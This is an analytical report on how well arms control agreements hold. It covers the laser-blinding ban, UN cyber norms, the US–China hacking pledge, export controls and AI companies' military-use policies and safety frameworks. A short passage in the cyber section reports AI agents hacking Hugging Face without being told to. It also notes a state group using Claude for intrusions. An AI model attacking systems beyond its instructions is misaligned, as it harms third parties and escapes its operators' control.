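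But blinding lasers had some value. Norinco was trying to sell one, and the US Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. Scharre and Lamberth also think blinding lasers would undoubtedly have had military value.

Armies gave up little under the protocol because it left them close substitutes. Crootof notes that dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and which American forces used in Iraq, can often achieve the same military purpose as blinding lasers. The difference between the two is partly a matter of distance. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds someone temporarily at one range will blind them permanently at a closer one, so armies still have lasers that can cause permanent blindness.

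Stigma probably helped the ban hold. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reports one observer's view that stigma ended the Laser Countermeasure System. The Pentagon cited the weapon's weight and low value, and both accounts may be true. The stigma did not match the suffering involved very closely, since an army may lawfully burn an enemy soldier to death with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* criticises this difference and asks whether governments should ban a specific technology based on the science and emotions of the time.

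Rich countries also had a selfish reason to want a ban. Experts at the ICRC's meetings predicted that blinding lasers would spread and that developed countries would keep their lead for twenty or thirty years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* says this argument helped persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the weapons. The Pentagon gave a similar reason in October 1995, saying it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

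Scharre and Lamberth partly credit the test of design intent, because a rule about a new weapon's purpose is likely to outlast one about its technical details. A limit on laser power low enough to prevent blindness might also have prohibited equipment that every modern army used. According to Human Rights Watch, an ordinary military rangefinder of the 1990s could reach about a megawatt for a few billionths of a second.

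The disadvantage is that intent is hard to prove. The 1995 Human Rights Watch report describes a German teenager who was watching an American tank on exercise from about 25 metres away when a laser flash damaged both his eyes. A doctor who saw only his injuries could not have known what the laser was for. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a training manual, the technical requirements the designers worked from, or a sales brochure, though few brochures state a weapon's purpose as openly as Norinco's did.

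It is also unclear how much the protocol's exact wording mattered. The Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System even though the exception for optical equipment might have allowed it. Doswald-Beck noticed at the time that states were following the protocol's general aim instead of exploiting its exceptions.

The timing of the ban also mattered. Most governments did not take the weapons seriously in the 1980s, and ICRC (2019) argues that the prospect of sales helped the campaign by changing that. But when the conference met, no army had organised its tactics around blinding lasers, and few officers' careers depended on them. If it had met ten years later, the Army might already have owned the 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers it had planned to buy.

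These reasons limit what the case can show about enforcement. In the earlier model of late detection, a penalty of 5 could never deter a cheat who stood to gain 10. If the gain is 1, the same penalty is enough whenever the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. A rule without inspectors can therefore last for decades when states have little to gain from breaking it, but might fail at once for a weapon that could win a war.

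### Is it a precedent for autonomous weapons?

Crootof argues that the protocol is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human. Drawing on her own study of past weapons bans and one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, she lists twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if armies have not yet adopted it, if the ban is clear and narrow, and if others can identify violations. Most of the twelve conditions favoured the ban on blinding lasers. She finds that only one clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons, namely that there is an active campaign for one.

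Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are uniquely effective where a human could not survive or react fast enough, and some were already in use by 2015. Governments knew what they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers, but nobody could say how far autonomous weapons might change war. Governments also disagreed about which weapons a ban would cover. She therefore compares autonomous weapons to submarines and crossbows, which earlier rulers and governments failed to ban. She still favours regulating autonomous weapons, ideally through a new convention with separate protocols on issues such as accountability and their spread.

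Human Rights Watch anticipated part of this objection in the memorandum that Crootof criticised. It acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not answer Crootof's doubt about whether states would keep one, because the features that make a weapon more dangerous can also make it harder to give up.

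The memorandum is more persuasive about dual-use technology. Several governments feared in 1995 that a ban would interfere with useful lasers, but the ban covered only one application and the rest of the technology kept advancing. Armies went on developing laser-guided weapons, and surgeons came to use lasers routinely to correct eyesight.

Crootof's list also has limits. Blinding lasers did not meet all twelve conditions either, because outsiders would struggle to prove a violation that depended on the designer's intent. The list does not show how much each condition matters, and a weapon's military value may outweigh several of the others.

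The design test would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A laser built to damage eyes needs a wavelength that reaches the retina and enough power to burn it. A remotely piloted drone may need only new software to choose its own targets, so an inspector who examined the aircraft could learn little about whether it was autonomous.

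## Do states keep agreements on how they use cyber tools?

Cyber weapons consist almost entirely of software, so inspecting hardware would reveal even less about them than about an autonomous drone. Governments have mostly agreed to limit how hacking tools are used while leaving everyone free to own them. They have repeatedly acted against the best-known of these rules, which protects power grids and other critical infrastructure. A US–Chinese promise not to steal commercial secrets was kept better, at least for a while.

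### Why the rules restrain use

A program that can break into a power company's computers fits on a memory stick. If a government deleted the program in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not know whether other copies existed. Hacking skills are hard to restrict too, because a bank's security staff look for weaknesses in much the same way as the people trying to rob it.

Inspection could also make a tool useless. Many of the best tools exploit a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. RUSI, a British defence research institute, puts the price of such an exploit for a web browser at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. It cites earlier research finding that exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaw. If a government showed its exploits to a rival's inspectors, the rival would learn which flaws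 to fix. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between inspection and secrecy is therefore especially severe for cyber tools.

States can lose control of their cyber tools even when no inspector has seen them. In April 2017, an unidentified group published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. By the end of June, attackers had used one of them in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, WannaCry and NotPetya. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

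Many governments also want hacking tools for their own police and spies. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), produced by a group open to all UN members, governments worried about the growing market in commercial hacking tools but insisted that any measures should still let states use such tools lawfully.

### The eleven norms

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms" for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly welcomed their report without a vote and called on all UN members to be guided by it, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. In shortened form, the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) are:

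| Norm | What a state should do or avoid |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure |
| b | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of identifying the attacker |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that violate international law |
| d | Share information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists |
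| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| f | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure |
| g | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| h | Respond to requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack |
| i | Protect the supply chain and try to stop malicious tools from spreading |
| j | Encourage people to report software flaws, and share remedies |
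| k | Not harm other states' cyber emergency teams, or use its own teams for attacks |

Only norms c, f and k forbid anything. Norm i comes closest to limiting capability, but it doesn't specify which tools count as malicious.

Norm f, on critical infrastructure, is conditional because applying it takes several judgements, though diplomats often summarise it as "don't attack critical infrastructure". It covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of services to the public, and only when the activity also breaches the state's obligations under international law. The laws of war sometimes let armies attack a power station that supports enemy forces, so the norm would not forbid every attack on a grid. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical.

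Since 2015, UN members have mostly worked on helping one another apply the norms. They added guidance on each norm in 2021 and eight confidence-building measures between 2022 and 2024, according to interface's *The New United Nations Mechanism on Cybersecurity*. One is a directory, opened in May 2024, of officials whom other governments can contact during an incident. The UN sends these officials a test message every six months.

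The 2025 report reaffirmed the eleven norms and left proposals for new ones under discussion. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* describes the text as significantly watered down. However, the report created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. Russia used that session to press for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). A treaty would give the rules more formal weight, but governments would still have to determine who had broken them.

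### What happened when states attacked infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, five months after the UN published the norms, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The European Union sanctioned a Russian military intelligence unit for these attacks in July 2020, and the United States charged six of its officers that October, nearly five years after the first blackout.

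The penalties did not stop the attacks. The security firm Mandiant found that the same unit caused another power cut in Ukraine in October 2022. Russia was also hitting the grid with missiles at the time, so it had little reason to fear sanctions for hacking it.

NotPetya began in June 2017, when attackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no workable way to recover their files by paying. The code disabled Ukrainian banks, government offices and transport systems, then spread abroad to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military, and the United States imposed sanctions the next month. Even if Russia had admitted to the attack, it could have argued that norm f covered only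 the intentional damage in Ukraine, and not the damage to ports and factories that the code reached by itself.

In May 2023, Microsoft and several governments revealed that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American infrastructure. The following February, US agencies reported that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, though it has not been shown to have disrupted anything. The group was hard to notice because it mostly used administrative tools already installed on the networks. The FBI removed malicious code from hundreds of routers that the group had used to hide its activity. China denied the accusation.

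Norm f forbids damage and impairment, so preparing to cause them may not violate it. As Volt Typhoon shows, a state can prepare for years without breaking such a rule, and the violation itself might then take minutes.

The norm's supporters have not always clearly followed it either. CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* notes that the United States got the language it wanted on critical infrastructure. But after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas.

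These cases don't prove that the norm has no effect, since nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. No one has publicly established that a state has used hacking to cause a blackout in a nuclear-armed rival. Fear of retaliation could explain that restraint just as well as the norm could, much as it did with poison gas in the Second World War.

### The promise not to steal for profit

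On 25 September 2015, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly support anyone who did. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, so whether a break-in violated it depended on its purpose.

The best evidence on compliance comes from the US security firm FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or supporting China's interests. The report counts 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of which affected organisations in the United States. FireEye's monthly count exceeded 70 in April 2014, was 40 in July 2015 and fell below five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

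The total therefore fell by more than 90 per cent, but nearly half of the decline came before July 2015, two months before the pledge. FireEye concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. Researchers were publicly exposing Chinese hackers. In May 2014, just before the decline began, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking. Reports that the United States was preparing sanctions appeared about a week before Xi and Obama made the pledge.

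People disagreed about which of these mattered. Some Obama administration officials treated the decline as proof that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, argued that exposing the hackers had helped Xi take control of people who were stealing without permission. On that account, the United States was cooperating with Xi more than coercing him. The explanations are compatible, and the timing alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

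The count is also limited to the networks that FireEye's customers and investigations covered. Victims often took months to discover an intrusion, so the figures for early 2016 probably missed some. The hackers may have moved to other targets. NDTV Gadgets' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* quotes a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky who had seen a surge of attacks on Russian government agencies and technology firms by groups using Chinese-language tools.

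FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain. In the nine months after the pledge, thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some copied nothing that FireEye could see. One collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them.

Some stolen files could help either a missile designer or a phone manufacturer. FireEye wrote that it could not determine the purpose of such thefts without seeing how someone eventually used the data. That evidence would be inside a Chinese ministry or company, and might not exist until years later. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can at least compare the amount of a chemical with its stated purpose. They could not make a similar comparison with a copied file, because military and commercial uses might require the same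 copy.

Later accusations had the same problem. In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with several thefts, including the theft of satellite navigation files from the American company Trimble in January 2016, four months after the pledge. Private researchers had linked the firm to Chinese intelligence, but the charges did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, which would have broken the pledge only if the government was involved.

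In late 2018, the US government charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that managed other firms' computers, which gave the hackers access to many businesses at once. American and British officials accused China of breaking its pledge, and China denied it. The United States and China were by then in a trade war, so Beijing also had less goodwill to lose. The pledge most likely reinforced a real decline in intrusions for a year or two and then lost much of its effect, although no later count is as detailed as FireEye's.

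### Working out who did it

Investigators call identifying an attacker *attribution*. FireEye describes it as a gradual accumulation of evidence in which no single clue is conclusive. Analysts first connect separate intrusions through shared tools, servers and habits. They look at language settings in the code, the hackers' working hours and the information the hackers try to steal, then ask who would have both the motive and the resources.

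Attackers can fake some of the evidence used to identify them. Code that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features imitating North Korean hackers' code, but the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack.

Connecting a group to a country still doesn't prove that its government gave the order. The Chinese groups FireEye studied included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye often could not tell how much direction they received. Proving a violation is harder because the UN norms and the Obama–Xi pledge both cover support that a government provides "knowingly". At the July 2026 UN session, delegates complained that states were using proxies to preserve deniability, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The UN has no investigators like the OPCW's who could settle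 these disputes.

Governments sometimes know who is responsible for a cyberattack long before they accuse anyone. Evidence that would persuade the public may also reveal how the government got it. In December 2014, the United States blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, less than a month after the attack became public. Many security researchers doubted the published evidence, and the *New York Times* then reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years. Disclosing that access would have made the accusation more credible, but the United States might have lost the access as a result.

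A state that accuses another of hacking may also look hypocritical. FireEye judged that the US campaign against Chinese hacking lost momentum in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance.

Governments have become faster at attributing cyberattacks when they prepare together. The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia for disabling the Viasat satellite network in Ukraine less than three months after the attack in February 2022. But a penalty several months later is still late if the attack was meant to help an invasion on its first day. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, argue from Estonia's experience that attackers keep their operations deniable enough to make the response "national and slow, rather than allied and fast".

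Indictments rarely lead to a trial. Neither the five Chinese officers charged in 2014 nor the six Russians charged in 2020 have appeared in an American court. Exceptions include Su Bin, a Chinese businessman arrested in Canada, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping steal designs for American military aircraft. Charges can also put evidence on the record and make foreign travel risky for the accused.

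Sanctions seem to have influenced China in 2015 more than they later influenced Russia. Xi was about to make a state visit, and Obama could still withhold the sanctions if China changed course. When Russian hackers cut off Ukrainian power in 2022, Russia was already under heavy sanctions, and the attack might help its war effort. In terms of the earlier deterrence model, Russia faced a small penalty for a large gain.

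### Attempts to restrict the tools

The main attempt to limit cyber capabilities concerns exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about forty countries, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Israel.

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, campaigners showed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes how this led Britain and France to seek export controls, which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in 2013. Under these controls, a company would need a licence to export certain tools, even if the buyer promised to use them lawfully.

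The drafters tried to avoid restricting research on malicious code. They defined "intrusion software" broadly as software that evades a device's defences to extract data or alter how a program runs. They controlled products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply these controls in 2015, security researchers objected that they would still cover ordinary defensive work. Someone who reports a flaw in foreign software has to explain to its maker how an attacker could exploit it, and under the proposal that explanation might have required an export licence. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* adds that researchers often send such reports to an anonymous company address, so they can't know the reader's nationality.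 A multinational company might also have needed permission to warn its own foreign offices about an attack.

Supporters of the controls also had a serious case. EFF (2015), the US digital rights group, documented evidence that exported surveillance tools had contributed to human rights abuses, and proposed narrower controls that would spare research. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the US government on changing the rules, called the rules' intent "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*. But she warned that they would prevent defenders from exchanging important information.

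The United States asked its partners to revise the agreement. They rejected most of its requests in 2016, but in December 2017 they exempted the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyber incidents. Grooten (2017), a security specialist who thought it reasonable for an arms control regime to cover digital weapons, welcomed the revision in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. American rules based on the revised text took effect in 2022, nine years after the original agreement.

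The exemptions made the rule depend partly on purpose. Code that demonstrates a flaw can be exported without a licence to the people fixing it, but may need one if it is sent to a spyware company. This protects researchers but lets exporters dispute whether they need a licence.

Export controls are easier to enforce against companies than the UN norms are against states. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling its product to Turkey without a licence. A government can also act alone, as the United States did in 2021 when it restricted sales of American technology to NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus. But these measures have not stopped the market from growing, and a supplier in one country can often replace a supplier in another.

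Britain and France started a broader effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. It brings governments together with technology companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, more than twenty governments backed a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, governments should control exports, supervise their own use of the tools, and avoid buying from irresponsible suppliers. Israel was not among the first signatories.

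The code's signatories accept that police and intelligence agencies can use commercial hacking tools legitimately, so the code does not ban them. Most of its commitments set conditions on who may buy the tools and under what supervision. Governments that are major customers could make the code effective by refusing to buy from companies that supply abusers. To do this, they would need to know more about their own suppliers, but would not need to inspect anyone's computers.

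### When AI finds the flaws

The UN norms date from a time when finding serious software flaws took skilled people months or years. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, found more than 500. Raieste and colleagues write that attackers once needed months to exploit a flaw after it became public, but now exploit some within hours.

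This makes norm j, on reporting software flaws, more important. A government that discovers a flaw has to choose between warning the software's maker and keeping the flaw secret to use for spying. American officials make this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process. AI companies now face a similar decision. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* discusses Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private equivalent of that process. In the project, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities. The UN norms are addressed to states, so they give little guidance on whom a company should warn first.

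Finding software flaws faster with AI could help either attackers or defenders. If defenders search their own software with the same models, a secret exploit may no longer stay useful for seven years, which would make hoarding exploits less attractive. If defenders patch slowly, attackers gain more. AI also seems likely to make attacks harder to attribute, because investigators rely on hackers' working hours and reused code, and an AI agent can work all night and write new code for each target.

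Hackers' use of AI has so far done less damage than many people feared. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* that evidence of malicious hackers using AI to damaging effect was "incredibly thin". Martin attributes this partly to the cost of advanced AI and the difficulty of obtaining it, and partly to companies' care in releasing their strongest models.

Martin is more concerned about who is responsible when AI agents attack without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Norm f covers damage that a state causes intentionally or knowingly supports. If a government's AI agent damaged another country's power grid without being told to, the government could truthfully deny that it intended the damage, and the victim would struggle to tell whether this was true. Martin wants AI companies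 to propose a workable system of legal accountability for what their agents do.

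## Have AI companies kept their use rules and their capability thresholds?

The UN wrote its cyber norms for states, but private companies decide who may use the most powerful AI models. They make promises about use in their usage policies and about capability in their frontier safety frameworks. A company can usually rewrite either kind of promise without asking anyone. Several did so between 2024 and 2026, so there are more revisions to study than clear violations.

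### How a company enforces a usage policy

Customers accept the usage policy as part of a contract, so the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. To find violations, it runs requests through classifiers, smaller models trained to flag forbidden subjects, and its staff review suspicious accounts. It also trains the main model to refuse some requests.

These methods catch some abuse, though often late. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them before Anthropic closed the accounts. Enforcement can also cost a company money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions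 with the Department of War*).

A company loses most of this control when customers run the model on their own computers. Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a policy that forbade military use. In 2024, it emerged that researchers connected to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it couldn't cut off their access because they had their own copy. Within days, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

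Classified work causes a similar problem even if the company keeps the weights to itself. The Pentagon's classified networks are isolated from the public internet, according to The Next Web. A company's ordinary staff cannot see what soldiers ask a model on such a network, so the company has to rely on filters, employees with security clearances or the customer's word.

### From no military use to any lawful use

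In January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Customers still could not use OpenAI's services to harm people or to develop or use weapons, but much military work involves neither. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

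The old rule was somewhat like "no gas" in its simplicity, because it is usually easy to tell whether a customer is an army. Under the new rule, somebody had to judge whether processing orders for a missile unit counted as using weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much military activity is lawful. But the old rule's clarity did not guarantee that OpenAI would enforce it. In 2023, the company would not say whether it would do so, and by the time it rewrote the rule, American military personnel seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

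Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. After the protest, Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

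Google deleted both pledges in February 2025, after more than six years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, defended the new principles in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with the same values should work together (Fortune, 2025). In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the digital rights group EPIC accused Google of breaking its promise.

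### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By early 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its contracts with Anthropic did not allow it to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, whether or not it was legal. The US government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was not reliable enough, but he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence.

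The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise military operations and that no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made a broader argument for the government in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it did not want to take part in operational decisions (Anthropic).

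Anthropic refused to remove the limits. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon then ended its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other suppliers from subcontracting work to Anthropic. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

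Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

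On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work.

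On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, suppliers will find it harder to enforce limits on military use. Without technical controls, a supplier has to trust the customer to obey the rule. Such controls may let the supplier stop a forbidden use, but they could also interrupt a permitted one, and the court accepted that possibility as a reason to exclude the supplier.

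### What the other companies signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Google said they had the same red lines as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but their contracts expressed them differently.

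| | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control over safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps full discretion |
| Google | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust filters at the government's request |
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon refused) | No fully autonomous weapons until the technology is reliable enough | Anthropic keeps its safeguards on both exceptions |

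OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the contract. The contract bans using AI to independently direct weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing in other cases. OpenAI says the contract continues to apply the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the government could not weaken the limit by changing them later.

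OpenAI relies more on technical controls. The Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the filters and has staff with security clearances working on the project. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board, which the contract does not allow. Restricting access to the cloud makes some uses much harder, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for other software to strike. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms.

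OpenAI's original contract prohibited "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Three days after reaching the deal, the company announced an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. The ban addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described, but it doesn't cover unintentional surveillance.

Google's limits are weaker still. Its contract reportedly says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human control (PYMNTS). But Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls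 on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Google said it remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

### Promises to withhold a model

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to invest in protecting unreleased weights from theft, and to publish their models' abilities and limitations. None of the commitments required a company to withhold a model that did badly in tests.

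In May 2024, before a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made commitments that went further. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them.

The companies also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, which was easier to check. xAI published only a draft by then, said it would finish within three months and took about six. In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its transparency commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the full safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and neither company faced a formal penalty.

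Some developers already had frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It later summarised the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025)). OpenAI and Google DeepMind made narrower promises. All three later added or expanded conditions about what their rivals were doing:

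| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level of danger (2023) | Some commitments apply only if rivals take similar precautions (2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards; stop developing those rated "critical" (2023) | May loosen requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (2025) |
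| Google DeepMind | If safeguards are not ready, put the model on hold or add other protections (2024) | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules (2025) |

Under its exception, OpenAI would loosen a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the decision publicly, and checking that the looser requirement would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An outsider could verify the announcement, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other two conditions.

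Anthropic made some allowance for rivals from the beginning. Under its 2023 policy, it could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The third version, in February 2026, changed the policy much more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a substantial update to a policy that originally committed Anthropic to pausing.

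Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will try to promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it commits to staying in line with them if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

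Anthropic's current policy still has capability thresholds, some quite specific. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to keep accelerating.

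Anthropic no longer has to pause when that threshold is crossed. Instead, it promises to take steps such as keeping comprehensive records of its AI development, testing its own safeguards and publishing a risk report with outside review. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but acknowledges that they may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

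### Why the companies loosened their promises

Anthropic says a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators (Semafor).

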